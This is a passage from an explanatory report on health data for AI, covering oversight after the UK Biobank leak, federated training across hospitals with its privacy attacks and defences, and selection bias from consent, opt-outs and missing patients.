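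The review after the leak was also largely internal. According to UK Biobank, the committee consisted of three of its own trustees, two outside members of its information governance committee and an independent security expert. The committee's secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who was also one of the seven executives it interviewed. The committee did criticise the organisation for policing researchers too slowly and for taking too long to inform the board and the participants, but participants still had to rely on UK Biobank's account of its own failure.

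medConfidential makes a similar complaint about HDR UK and the Foresight model, arguing that the organisation at the centre of that dispute "faces no consequences". An airlock couldn't have settled that dispute, because it was about whether the training should have gone ahead at all.

The objection is a sound criticism of the Five Safes on their own, but it isn't a reason to give up secure environments. A custodian that sends out copies is no easier to restrain, and its mistakes are harder to reverse. The framework needs an outside body with the power to say no. In the UK Biobank case, NHS England and the government had some of that power because they controlled the supply of GP records. They insisted on output checks before supplying them, so those records weren't on the platform when the leak happened.

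Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from the UK Biobank case that oversight has to continue for as long as anyone uses the data, and that approving researchers at the start isn't enough. In their view, logs and secure environments are useful only if some institution has to answer for what the logs show. UK Biobank's platform provider had audit logs going back to mid-2024, but UK Biobank received them and began to review them only after the data were on sale.

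The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published in July, sets out how government-funded custodians of genetic data should decide on applications and provide access. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), it relies on secure data environments, limits on access from abroad and measures based on the Five Safes. Because it is guidance, its force depends on whether the government is prepared to withhold money or data from custodians that ignore it. UK Biobank expects its platform to be ready for NHS England to assess as a secure data environment by the end of 2027, more than three years after it made the platform the default.

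## Federated training across hospitals

Some hospitals refuse to send their records to another organisation's secure environment, and others have no legal power to do so. Federated training sends the model to the hospitals instead, so the records don't have to be gathered in one place. The standard way to combine the hospitals' updates to the model is federated averaging, which Google researchers proposed in 2017 (Shi, Li and Cai, *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, 2026).

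### One round of averaging

A coordinator, which may be a university, a company or one of the hospitals, sends every hospital a copy of the model with weights w. Each hospital trains its copy for a set number of steps and sends back an update Δ, the difference between its new weights and w. The coordinator then averages the updates, giving each hospital a share in proportion to its number of patients:

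new weights = w + Σ (nₖ/n) × Δₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training patients at hospital k, and n is the total. The coordinator sends out the new weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose one hospital has 9,000 patients and another has 1,000. For a particular weight, the large hospital sends an update of 0.2 and the small one sends 0.6. The average is

(0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.24

The small hospital's patients have little effect on the model. The change would have been 0.2 without their records and 0.6 with their records alone. The coordinator could weight both hospitals equally, which would produce a change of 0.4, but each patient at the small hospital would then count nine times as much as a patient at the large one.

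Weighting by patients has a good mathematical justification. If each hospital takes a single training step using all its records, the weighted average is exactly the step that training on pooled records would have taken. But a model may need many thousands of steps, and exchanging model weights after each one would be very slow. Hospitals therefore take many steps per round, and the result no longer matches that of training on pooled records.

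### When the hospitals differ

Suppose two equally large hospitals each train until one weight fits their own records best. The best value is 0 at the first hospital and 1 at the second, so the average is 0.5. But a wrong value does nine times as much damage at the second hospital, because far more of its patients have the disease in question. Pooled training would minimise

w² + 9(w − 1)²

which gives w = 0.9. Federated averaging misses this because the coordinator learns where each hospital ended up, but not how much the difference matters to its patients.

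Hospitals can differ in their patients, their scanners and the way they code the same event. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, an August 2026 study, used intensive-care records from three US health systems. African Americans made up 55% of the patients at the University of Chicago, 12% at Northwestern Medicine and 7% at a Boston hospital.

The first remedy is to agree on a common format. In the August 2026 study, experts had mapped all three systems' records to a shared list of drugs, tests and vital signs. The team also used the Boston data to divide each type of test result into ten bands, then applied the same bands everywhere. Without this work, the same code could mean different things in Chicago and Boston, and averaging would mix those meanings.

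Hospitals can also exchange weights more often so that their copies of the model diverge less. With a single exchange at the end of training, the model's average AUC for predicting patients' outcomes was 0.767. It rose to 0.779 with five rounds and 0.781 with ten, and 50 rounds brought no further gain. The model had 76.9 million weights, so at four bytes per weight, ten rounds with three hospitals would transfer only about 18 gigabytes in total.

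Another remedy, FedProx, adds a penalty to each hospital's training that grows as the local weights move away from the shared model's. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) found that FedProx matched pooled training, though results got worse as more institutions joined. A hospital can also keep a version of the model adapted to its own patients. More sophisticated averaging doesn't always help. In the August 2026 study, FedAdam, which adapts the size of each change to the shared model, scored 0.13 to 0.17 below pooled training, far worse than plain averaging.

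### What an update can reveal

Someone who gets hold of a hospital's update can try to work backwards to the records behind it. The attacker starts with a guess, such as an average chest X-ray, and calculates the update that the model would have produced from it. They then adjust the guess, step by step, to bring the two updates closer. If g* is the hospital's update and g(x) is the update that an image x would produce, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

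distance between g(x) and g*

In gradient inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct training data from the model update a hospital sends. The attacker needs the current model and that hospital's individual update, so the most likely attackers are the coordinator and anyone who has broken into its server.

In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested these attacks on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They simulated eight hospitals with between 8 and 512 training images each, and a ninth with only one. The attack recovered a recognisable image from the ninth hospital but not from the others. Late in training, the images it produced for the other hospitals looked like real chest X-rays, but none matched a patient in the data.

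Valadi, Beerens and colleagues also found that the attack usually fails (*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, 2025). They tried it on five modern image networks in their standard form, using everyday photographs. Only one network leaked a partly recognisable picture, and only when the update came from a single image. With two images, the result was almost entirely noise.

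Both teams had a commercial interest in reassuring results. NVIDIA employed all of the first team and Scaleout Systems employed most of the second, and both companies develop software for federated training. But Valadi and colleagues warn that small networks and low-resolution images, which are common in medical imaging, resemble the set-ups where their attack worked. An earlier study, *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), considered any batch of fewer than 32 images unsafe.

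A hospital with thousands of patients is in a much better position than one with a handful. In the August 2026 study's ten-round set-up, each update reflected about 1,500 to 4,600 patients, depending on the health system. A clinic that contributes three cases of a rare cancer is closer to the ninth hospital in the X-ray test and should combine its data with a larger site's or stay out of the training.

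Attacks are also improving. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that recover large batches, combine information from several rounds or extract text from language models. Hatamizadeh and Valadi each assumed in their tests that the coordinator follows the rules, but a malicious coordinator, like the one Ziller and colleagues simulated, can recover far more. Hospitals can guard against this by inspecting the model and the training settings before running anything.

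Regulators may act on a smaller risk than engineers would. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The data protection authority concluded in 2023 that the shared weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could expose. The project was not extended. The pilot used tables of patient data, so experiments on photographs can't show whether the authority was too cautious. According to Valadi and colleagues, Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated training, provided that someone assesses the risks of each project.

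### Hiding the updates from the coordinator

The coordinator needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation lets it calculate that sum without seeing any single hospital's update. In the example with 10,000 patients, the hospitals' weighted contributions were 0.18 and 0.06. The two hospitals agree on a secret random number, say 5. The large hospital adds it and the small one subtracts it, so the coordinator receives 5.18 and −4.94. It can't work out either hospital's contribution from these numbers, but it can add them to get the correct sum, 0.24.

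In this example, the large hospital knows that it contributed 0.18, so when the new model comes back it can subtract that from 0.24 and learn the small hospital's contribution. Secure aggregation hides a hospital's contribution from the other hospitals only if at least three take part, and even then the others could work it out by combining what they know. Secure aggregation also prevents the coordinator from inspecting a single hospital's update for mistakes or sabotage.

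Secure aggregation encrypts the aggregation step, but as Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out, somebody could still extract patients' details from the model after training.

Hospitals can instead add random noise to their updates before sending them, a method called local noise. This protects them even if the coordinator is dishonest, but it adds more noise than a trusted coordinator would need. If K equally large hospitals each add noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the average is σ/√K. A trusted coordinator could protect the released average equally well by adding the noise once to the sum, which leaves only σ/K in the average. With 25 hospitals, local noise therefore leaves five times as much noise in the average. Hospitals can avoid most of this extra noise if each adds only a small share and secure aggregation ensures that the coordinator sees only the total.

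Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that adding enough noise stopped the leak from the hospital with one image but made the shared model less accurate. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* reports that local noise markedly reduced accuracy, especially under strict privacy settings. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, explain that adding the same amount of noise everywhere either harms the model or leaves the sensitive parts of an image exposed. To provide the formal guarantee of differential privacy, hospitals must limit each patient's influence as well as add noise.

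### Two large early projects

The best-known early project, EXAM, predicted how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. Dayan and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*. Twenty institutions around the world trained the model on chest X-rays, vital signs and blood tests. Its average AUC was above 0.92 for predictions 24 and 72 hours ahead. Averaged across the sites, its AUC was 16% higher than that of models each institution had trained alone.

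*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati et al., 2022) reports on the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) study, in which 71 sites on six continents trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on scans of 6,314 patients. Compared with a model trained on public data, the federated model was 33% better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would target and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour.

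These projects show that dozens of hospitals can train a model together without pooling their records. They don't show how much accuracy the hospitals lost by not pooling, because neither comparison included a model trained on pooled records. FeTS compared its model with one trained on far fewer patients' records, so much of its gain presumably came from the extra data.

### Federated, pooled and single-hospital training compared

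Measuring how much performance is lost through federated averaging requires pooling the same records for comparison, which federated training is meant to avoid. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* allows this comparison because it reports both federated and pooled training. The study used records from 122,251 intensive-care patients, and its models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later outcomes, including death, low blood pressure and the need for a ventilator. The table gives the average AUC on patients held back from training. The federated model was trained with plain averaging for ten rounds.

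| Training data | Chicago | Northwestern | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own records | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| All three, federated | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| All three, pooled | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |

The margins of error are about 0.01, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the federated model was no better at any of the three systems than a model trained on that system's own records, and pooling helped only a little. The team concludes that the main difficulty is using one hospital's records to improve predictions at another, however the records are combined.

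Federation was more useful when the researchers simulated a hospital with few records. In that case, a model trained at the other two systems usually beat one trained locally until the local hospital had about 3,000 training examples. A small hospital, or one that has just started keeping usable records, therefore has the most to gain, although federated averaging gives it the least influence on the shared model.

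Other recent results are more favourable. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) compared single-centre, federated and pooled training across 25 centres. The average AUC was 0.845 for single-centre models and 0.872 for both federated and pooled training, and 24 of the 25 centres did better with federation than alone. However, the federated method tailored a model to each centre, while pooled training produced one model for all of them. Some of the gain may have come from that tailoring, and the pooled model might also have improved if each centre had adapted it.

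Gains can also be concentrated in one task. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes two centres that trained a model to outline organs on children's scans before radiotherapy of the upper abdomen, so that doctors can avoid damaging them. Few centres have many such scans. The federated model performed well at both centres, whereas each local model did worse at the other centre. At one centre, the federated model outlined the right kidney significantly better than the local model, but its average gains were very small. One pass through the training data took 168 seconds at one centre and 82 at the other. If they exchanged weights after every pass, the faster centre would wait a total of about 24 hours over 1,000 passes.

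The broadest evidence is *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 160 studies published up to March 2024. Most of the decentralised models were federated, and the rest used related methods that also keep records at separate sites. Decentralised models had a higher AUC than single-site models in 82% of comparisons. Models trained on pooled records had a higher AUC than decentralised models in only 51% of comparisons, but they had better accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly) in 78%.

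The gap between these two measures arises because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while accuracy also depends on where the hospital sets the threshold between "ill" and "well". A federated model may rank patients well but need a different threshold at each hospital. When both the federated and pooled models scored at least 80%, pooling typically added only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. In up to 18% of comparisons, though, only the pooled model reached 80%. In those cases, the federated model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it finds, was typically 16 points lower, a difference that would matter a great deal in cancer screening.

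Many of the 8,149 comparisons behind these percentages are between versions of the same model on the same data, so they aren't all independent. Studies that split up a public dataset are also easier to run and publish than ones involving real hospitals. The review therefore suggests that federated training usually beats training alone and often comes close to pooling the data, but a large hospital should check that the shared model beats its own before using it.

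### Few systems reach patients

Most published federated systems have never run across real hospitals. Researchers often divide one dataset into parts and treat each part as a hospital. Shi and colleagues describe a brain-tumour study in which results improved as the number of institutions rose from 50 to 100. They also say that the scans came from a public dataset supplied by 13 institutions, so most of the 100 can't have been real institutions.

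Of the 68 cancer-imaging studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed, six trained a model across genuinely separate sites and 12 tested one on external data. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (2026) found a higher share of multi-site training, with nine of 22 studies using real data from several sites. Only six tested the model at a site left out of training or on other external data, and only two fully reported whether predicted risks matched patient outcomes.

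Estimates of real-world use depend on what counts as use. A 2024 review by Teo and colleagues covered 612 healthcare studies and classed 5.2%, or about 32, as real-life applications. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026) puts the share of studies reporting real-world clinical deployment at 13%, and describes imaging as closest to readiness because scans are more standardised than patient records. Neither figure measures benefit to patients. *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities* (2024), which reviewed studies up to May 2024, concluded that most of the systems were unfit for clinical use because of flaws in their methods.

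Federated training requires a lot of work between institutions. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) describes a network of nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia that ran from 2022 to 2025. The network aimed to train language models on clinical notes to detect medical implants and harmful drug reactions. Configuring firewalls alone took weeks, and the partners spent months on a shared data model and a code of conduct. Every site needed a team to do work that one engineer could have done on pooled data.

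Peltonen and Chomutare call the network a success because nine institutions managed to work together, but they report no results for a trained model. Their commentary is therefore good evidence of the effort coordination takes, but offers little evidence about what hospitals gain from it. They also argue that pooling the records would make many of the same problems worse. That is plausible for problems of trust, but less so for engineering problems, since a single secure environment needs only one installation.

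### What the hospitals still have to agree

Each hospital still needs a lawful basis for training on its own patients' records. Ethics boards in Chicago and at Northwestern approved the August 2026 study, which used the Boston records under a data use agreement. Each hospital also has to exclude patients who have opted out, because the coordinator never sees the records.

The hospitals need common definitions. The August 2026 study counted blood pressure as low if the average pressure fell below 65 or the upper reading below 90. If one hospital had used 100 for the upper reading, the shared model would have learned a mixture of two outcomes. An analyst with pooled records might notice that one hospital had unusually many cases, but in a federation somebody at each site has to check that its definitions match the others.

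The hospitals also need a contract covering the model. Peltonen and Chomutare say that nobody has settled who owns a model trained on data from several institutions and countries. Suppose five hospitals train a sepsis model and a company offers to buy it. The contract should specify whether one hospital can block the sale, how the hospitals would share the money, and who pays if the model leaks a patient's details. It should also cover what happens when a hospital leaves, since its past updates remain in the weights. If the hospitals jointly decide why and how to use the records, the GDPR treats them as joint controllers and requires them to divide their duties in an agreement.

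Federated training also needs a coordinator. In *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (2026), Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues propose that one secure environment in the European Health Data Space take this role and exchange updates with the others. The updates would have to stay within this trusted network because they might not be anonymous. The developer would receive only the final model, after the health data access body had assessed the privacy risk and approved its release. The proposal is part of TEHDAS2's non-binding guidance, and they describe their requirements for federated computing as tentative.

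European law doesn't force companies to use federated training. The regulation requires a secure environment and encourages bringing the analysis to the data, but Lehväslaiho and colleagues note that it doesn't oblige access bodies to offer federated computing. They expect that most projects will still have all their data in one environment. Scott (2026), in *Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework*, overstates the law by writing that companies must invest in federated infrastructure to comply. Scott's warning that federated training is slower and takes more work is better supported.

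### Whether federation replaces permits or consent

Supporters of federated training are partly right when they argue that, if no record leaves the hospital, nobody has received any patient data and no permission is needed. A hospital that keeps its records in place avoids the risks of a second copy, such as the downloads that UK Biobank lost track of. This safeguard can help the hospital show that its use of the records is proportionate.

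Federated training still uses patients' records. A patient who doesn't want a company to profit from her scans has the same objection whether the company copies them or sends its model to the hospital to train on them. Lehväslaiho and colleagues assume that a federated project in the European Health Data Space would still need a data permit covering every source.

The argument is strongest where the law treats use and sharing differently, as Germany's Health Data Use Act does for hospitals' own treatment records. Several German hospitals might therefore be able to train a model together without asking patients, if each used only its own records and sent out only model updates. Their permission would come from the Act, which would cover sending the updates only if they couldn't be traced to a patient. A hospital with thousands of patients and secure aggregation could reasonably argue to a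 regulator that its updates meet this condition, but a clinic with three patients probably couldn't.

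## Patients missing from the data and the bias this causes

If a hospital stays out of a federated project, none of its patients' records are in the training data. If those patients resemble the patients at the hospitals that joined, their absence does little harm. If they are poorer or sicker, the model may be wrong about people like them, and its developers may never notice because they have no records to check it against.

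### Four ways to be missing

Some people have no record because nobody treated them. A man who can't afford a doctor may have high blood pressure for years without anyone measuring it. Developers sometimes also leave out people who do have records, as the Comet team did with those who rarely saw a doctor.

Other people do see a doctor, but their records are incomplete or misleading. For example, a record may show that a doctor prescribed a drug but not that the patient stopped taking it after a week.

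Some patients are missing from the data because they refused consent, opted out or didn't answer a letter asking for permission. Others are missing because their hospital doesn't take part. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*, looked at 56 studies that gave the location of their patients. Forty of them used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients.

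### When absence causes bias

Statisticians classify missing data by the reason they are missing. Let S = 1 if a person's record is in the data, let X be facts that the developer knows about the whole population, such as how many people there are of each age, and let Y be the disease. Records are missing at random if

P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X)

When records are missing at random, sick people are as likely to be in the data as healthy people of the same age. Old people may still be missing far more often than young ones, so the name is misleading. Records are missing not at random if illness still affects who is in the data after the developer has allowed for age and everything else in X.

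Suppose 1,200 of the 10,000 people in a minority group (12%) have a disease, and 2,000 people opt out, of whom 480 (24%) have it. That leaves 720 cases among 8,000 people, or 9%. A model calibrated on these records, meaning that its average prediction for the group matches the group's rate in the data, understates the group's risk by a quarter. If doctors use the model to offer a scan to anyone whose risk is above 10%, they won't offer one to a typical member of this group, whose actual risk is 12%.

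Adding more records of the same kind doesn't correct the bias. Going from 8,000 records to 800,000 would reduce the sampling error of the 9% figure from about 0.3 percentage points to about 0.03, but the figure would still be wrong, and the developer would be more confident in it.

In general, if a share q of people opt out, and the disease is k times as common among them as among those who stay, the rate in the data is the true rate multiplied by

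1 / [1 + q(k − 1)]

Here q is 0.2 and k is 24/9, which gives 0.75.

Whether the developer can correct this depends on why sick people opted out. Suppose the reason was age. Of 3,000 people over 60, 26% have the disease and 1,800 opt out. Of 7,000 younger people, 6% have it and 200 opt out. The totals are the same as before, but within each age group the sick and the healthy opt out equally often. The developer can learn from a census how many older people there are, and count each of the 1,200 who remain as 2.5 people and each of the 6,800 younger ones as about 1.03. The older people include 312 cases and the younger ones 408, so the estimated number of cases is

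(312 × 2.5) + (408 × 1.03) ≈ 1,200

which is the true figure. This is inverse probability weighting, so called because each record counts for one divided by its chance of being in the data. A model that uses age to make its predictions would get the risk right at each age even without the weights.

But if people opted out because the disease carries a stigma, weighting by age wouldn't correct the error, and no one could detect it from the remaining 8,000 records.

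### How asking for consent changes the sample

*Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies with 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% of whom agreed to the use of their records. Those who agreed differed from the rest, but in no consistent direction. Three of the six studies that looked at race found that white patients were more likely to agree, and two found no difference. All six studies that looked at health found differences, but the patients who agreed were sicker in two and less disabled in two others. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction for consent bias.

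*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a later review by de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), covered 15 studies. On average, 84% of patients agreed when they had to opt in. In the one study that used only an opt-out, 96.8% of patients remained included. The 84% is higher than many hospitals could expect, because more than four-fifths of the patients came from three large studies in which patients were asked face to face, by telephone or during hospital registration. When researchers asked by post, only 56.5% agreed.

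The best comparison in the review is a trial that randomly assigned Australian mothers to opt-in or opt-out consent for linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. The share who took part was 21% when mothers had to reply to join and 95.6% when they had to reply to refuse. Most people in such a trial are evidently not expressing a strong view either way.

de Man and colleagues conclude that people who opt in are better educated and better off. That is plausible, but each of these differences rests on only one or two of their studies.

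Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023) report in *REPRESENT* that Geneva's university hospital wrote to 44,819 recent inpatients asking for general consent to research, and 23% signed. The signers were older than those who didn't respond and more often Swiss (64% against 48%), perhaps partly because the letter was initially in French. Among signers and non-responders together, 5.1% had cancer, compared with 7.6% of signers alone. For dementia, the figures were 1.9% and 1.4%. Data from the signers would therefore overstate cancer by half and understate dementia by about a quarter, the same error as in the invented example. These figures exclude the 2,761 patients who refused, because hospital policy barred the researchers from using their data.

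A sample with the right ethnic mix can still misrepresent how common a disease is. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, studied 2,202 American veterans having their first prostate biopsy. A waiver of consent let the team use all the men's records, but the team had also asked them to join a separate study that required written consent. Black men were about as likely to agree as others, but biopsies found cancer in 58% of the men who agreed and 69% of those who didn't. The gap might have been smaller if the men had been asked only for the use of their records, since the separate study also involved giving blood and filling in questionnaires.

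### UK Biobank's healthy volunteers

UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% joined. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that the participation rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. The volunteers smoked less and were less often obese than other people of their age. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was lower than the national rate by 46% for men and 56% for women.

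Fry and colleagues argue that researchers can still use unrepresentative volunteers to study what causes disease. Smoking damages volunteers' lungs as it does everyone else's, so a study doesn't need a representative sample to find the link. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* cites some support for this argument from a comparison with 18 other cohorts, in which associations with risk factors had the same direction but differed in strength.

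The argument is weaker for clinical models, because a doctor needs to know whether a patient's risk is 9% or 12%, as well as what raises it. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* found that established scores for heart disease and stroke tended to overestimate risk in UK Biobank, as one would expect in a healthier group. If developers adjusted the scores to fit these volunteers, the scores could underestimate risk for everyone else.

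Selection bias can even distort the measured links between risk factors and health. van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared the volunteers with census data on the population that UK Biobank had invited. Older volunteers were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, the reverse of the pattern in the census. The team then weighted each volunteer using facts such as age, education, employment and home ownership. Compared with the most active volunteers, the least active had a death rate that was 34% higher before weighting and about twice as high after it.

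On average, the weights removed 87% of the bias in the associations that the team could check against the census. This figure somewhat overstates how well the weights work, because the team built them from the same census facts. When the team left out the two facts involved in each association, the figure fell to 69%. Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few under-represented people have to stand in for many others. The weighted sample of about 491,000 was only as informative as a representative one of roughly 157,000.

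### Who opts out in England

England's National Data Opt-out removes far fewer people from the data. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* puts the opt-out rate at 5.62% at the end of May 2026. The most detailed breakdown, in *NHS national data opt-outs* by Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), is for June 2021, when campaigns against a new GP database had pushed the rate to 4.97%. The rate was higher among women (5.5%) than men (4.4%), and highest among people in their thirties (6.4%). Only 1.4% of children under ten and 2.8% of people aged 90 or over had opted out. The rate was 2.3% in Doncaster and 11.4% in Oldham, but there was no clear link with the deprivation of the area around a GP practice.

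medConfidential agrees that deprivation makes little difference and argues that opt-outs have "no material effect" on research (medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers*, 2026). If they did harm, it says, researchers would have published the evidence. That is a weak argument, because researchers can't see the records of people who opted out and so can't measure what they are missing. Tazare and colleagues make this point themselves, and they show how opt-outs could distort a study only with an invented example.

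By the formula above, if the disease were again 24/9 times as common among people who opt out, an opt-out rate of 5.62% would make the disease rate in the data about 9% too low, and Oldham's 2021 opt-out rate would make it 16% too low. A national average is therefore fairly reliable unless people who opt out are very different from the rest, but a model's predictions for one town or one ethnic group may not be.

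Ethnicity is the main gap in the evidence. Tazare and colleagues cite data from 2017 in which Black people opted out more often than white or Asian people, but couldn't repeat the analysis. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* gives figures by age, gender, area and deprivation, but not by ethnicity. Rocher and Morley warn that minority ethnic groups are among the least willing to share their data and the most likely to suffer from poorly targeted models.

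NHS England could largely establish which groups are underrepresented in the data without releasing anyone's record. In January 2017, NHS Digital compared opt-outs with hospital data and found higher opt-out rates in some groups of patients, according to *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data*. Publishing opt-out counts every year, by ethnicity and broad diagnosis, would show developers how large a correction they might need.

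People who withdraw their records after a model is trained may also differ from those who don't. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that people may react to one another's requests or coordinate them, so developers can't assume withdrawals are random.

### What trained models learn from the gaps

A model can learn patterns caused by gaps in its data as if they were facts about disease. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, which learned from 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict more than 1,000 diseases. UK Biobank had hospital records for some periods of people's lives and GP records for others. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicted rates ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another hospital record. Some of this difference is real, since people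 who have been in hospital are often sicker, but the developers concluded that part of it came from how UK Biobank assembled its data.

Delphi-2M's average AUC fell only from 0.69 to 0.67 when the model was tested on Danish records without retraining. That is encouraging, but AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a model that gave everyone three-quarters of their true risk would score as well as a correct one. To find such an error, developers have to compare predicted with actual rates in each group.

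Gaps in patient records can worsen a model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Getzen and colleagues (2023), in *Mining for Equitable Health*, deleted events from intensive-care records to simulate patchy care. The deletions worsened disease prediction most for groups that tend to get or seek less healthcare. Deleting related events together, as if a patient had missed a whole course of treatment, worsened prediction more than deleting events at random.

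*Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of training models on records that don't show whether patients followed their treatment. With the training set fixed at 300 patients, models became less accurate as the share who had not followed their treatment rose from 0% to 90%, and the gaps between Black and non-Black patients widened. Removing those patients improved accuracy and narrowed the gaps. Removing them as a general remedy is risky, because a model would then have no training data on people who can't afford their drugs or can't tolerate them. Recording why patients stopped would be better.

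Privacy measures can also bias the data, because a hospital might leave out the patients who are easiest to identify, and these patients often have unusual conditions. *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing* (2025) found that models did better when the hospital kept everyone and anonymised the data further instead of leaving these patients out.

Missing data doesn't always cause bias, so an incomplete dataset may still be usable. In *Inverse-probability weighting and multiple imputation for evaluating selection bias*, height and weight measurements missing from children's records caused no significant bias in estimates of obesity at ages 6 to 9 or 10 to 14.

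### How the four arrangements compare

Opt-in consent leaves out the most patients, and the Geneva figures show how badly it can distort disease rates when the hospital asks by letter. An opt-out leaves out far fewer, though it can still cause bias if the patients who object differ from the rest. Most hospitals should prefer an opt-out if their main concern is accuracy for every group.

Permits can bring in patients whose hospitals would stay out of a voluntary scheme, although the exemption for the smallest providers may still leave out the patients of a village doctor. When an access body wants to limit the data, a random sample like the French one is safer than leaving out certain kinds of patient. Random sampling makes rare diseases harder to study but doesn't distort how common they appear.

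A secure environment can make bias easier to find, because the operator can more safely allow researchers to use details such as ethnicity and postcode, but it doesn't add missing patients to the data. Its output checks can also hide evidence of bias. If a model missed seven cancers in a small ethnic group, a rule against releasing counts below ten would block that result. Checkers could instead allow a combined figure for several years or hospitals.

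Federated training can bring in hospitals that refuse to share their records, but it requires work at each site, so small and poorly funded hospitals are the most likely to drop out. Under any of the four arrangements, strict differential privacy can make a model perform even worse on rare conditions.

None of them helps people who never see a doctor.

### Correcting for the missing patients

According to *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research*, Rothstein and Shoben argue that critics overestimate consent bias and that statistical methods can correct it, though others dispute this. They are right when the developer knows why people took part, as in the example with age. Weighting can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded, and it works badly when a group is almost absent. If only one in 200 people from a group is in the data, that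 person counts as 200, and one unusual illness can change the result. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, a study of a hospital biobank in Los Angeles, warns that extreme weights can have a large effect.

Developers can at least estimate how bad the problem might be. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, give the example of Epic's sepsis model, which learned from three health systems and drew criticism for working poorly when hospitals across the United States used it. They calculate a ceiling on a model's average error in the whole population:

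average over the training patients of (w × φ × error)

The factor w is larger for types of patients under-represented in the data, based on traits such as income that are also known for the population. The factor φ allows for the worst case on other causes of selection, such as disability, that the developer can see only in the training data. In tests with simulated and real gaps, the ceiling stayed fairly close to the true error. The method assumes that the data record every important cause of selection and include some people of every type, so it can't rule out harm from opt-outs made for unknown reasons.

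The most direct remedy is to collect the missing data. A hospital can translate its consent letters, ask for consent in person or work with clinics that treat uninsured people. Targeted recruitment gives researchers more data from under-represented groups to weight, but it doesn't replace weighting. The US research programme All of Us set out to recruit a diverse group of volunteers, and researchers still weighted its data to match the national population more closely (*Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, 2025).

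Developers also need to report results for each group. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* describes how older heart-risk scores were not equally accurate for white, South Asian and Black patients in Britain. The developers of later QRISK scores added ethnicity and deprivation and checked the predictions for each group.

The STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024 after consultation with more than 350 people from 58 countries, are meant to make such checks routine. Under them, those who supply a dataset should explain who is in it, who is missing and why, and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. Developers should identify groups that a model might harm, test the model on those groups and report any differences. The recommendations are voluntary, and a developer who follows them may still have a biased model, but a hospital would know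 about the bias before buying the model.

### Needing ethnicity to detect bias

Data protection law requires developers to collect no more data than they need, and ethnicity is among the data the GDPR protects most strictly. A developer may therefore leave it out, especially if the model doesn't use it to make predictions. In the example, nobody could then identify the group, so nobody could discover that the model predicts 9% for it when the true rate is 12%.

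Leaving ethnicity out of the data doesn't stop a model from treating groups differently, since postcode, language and patterns of care can act as proxies for it. But including it makes people in small groups easier to identify, and they may have good reasons to distrust whoever holds the data.

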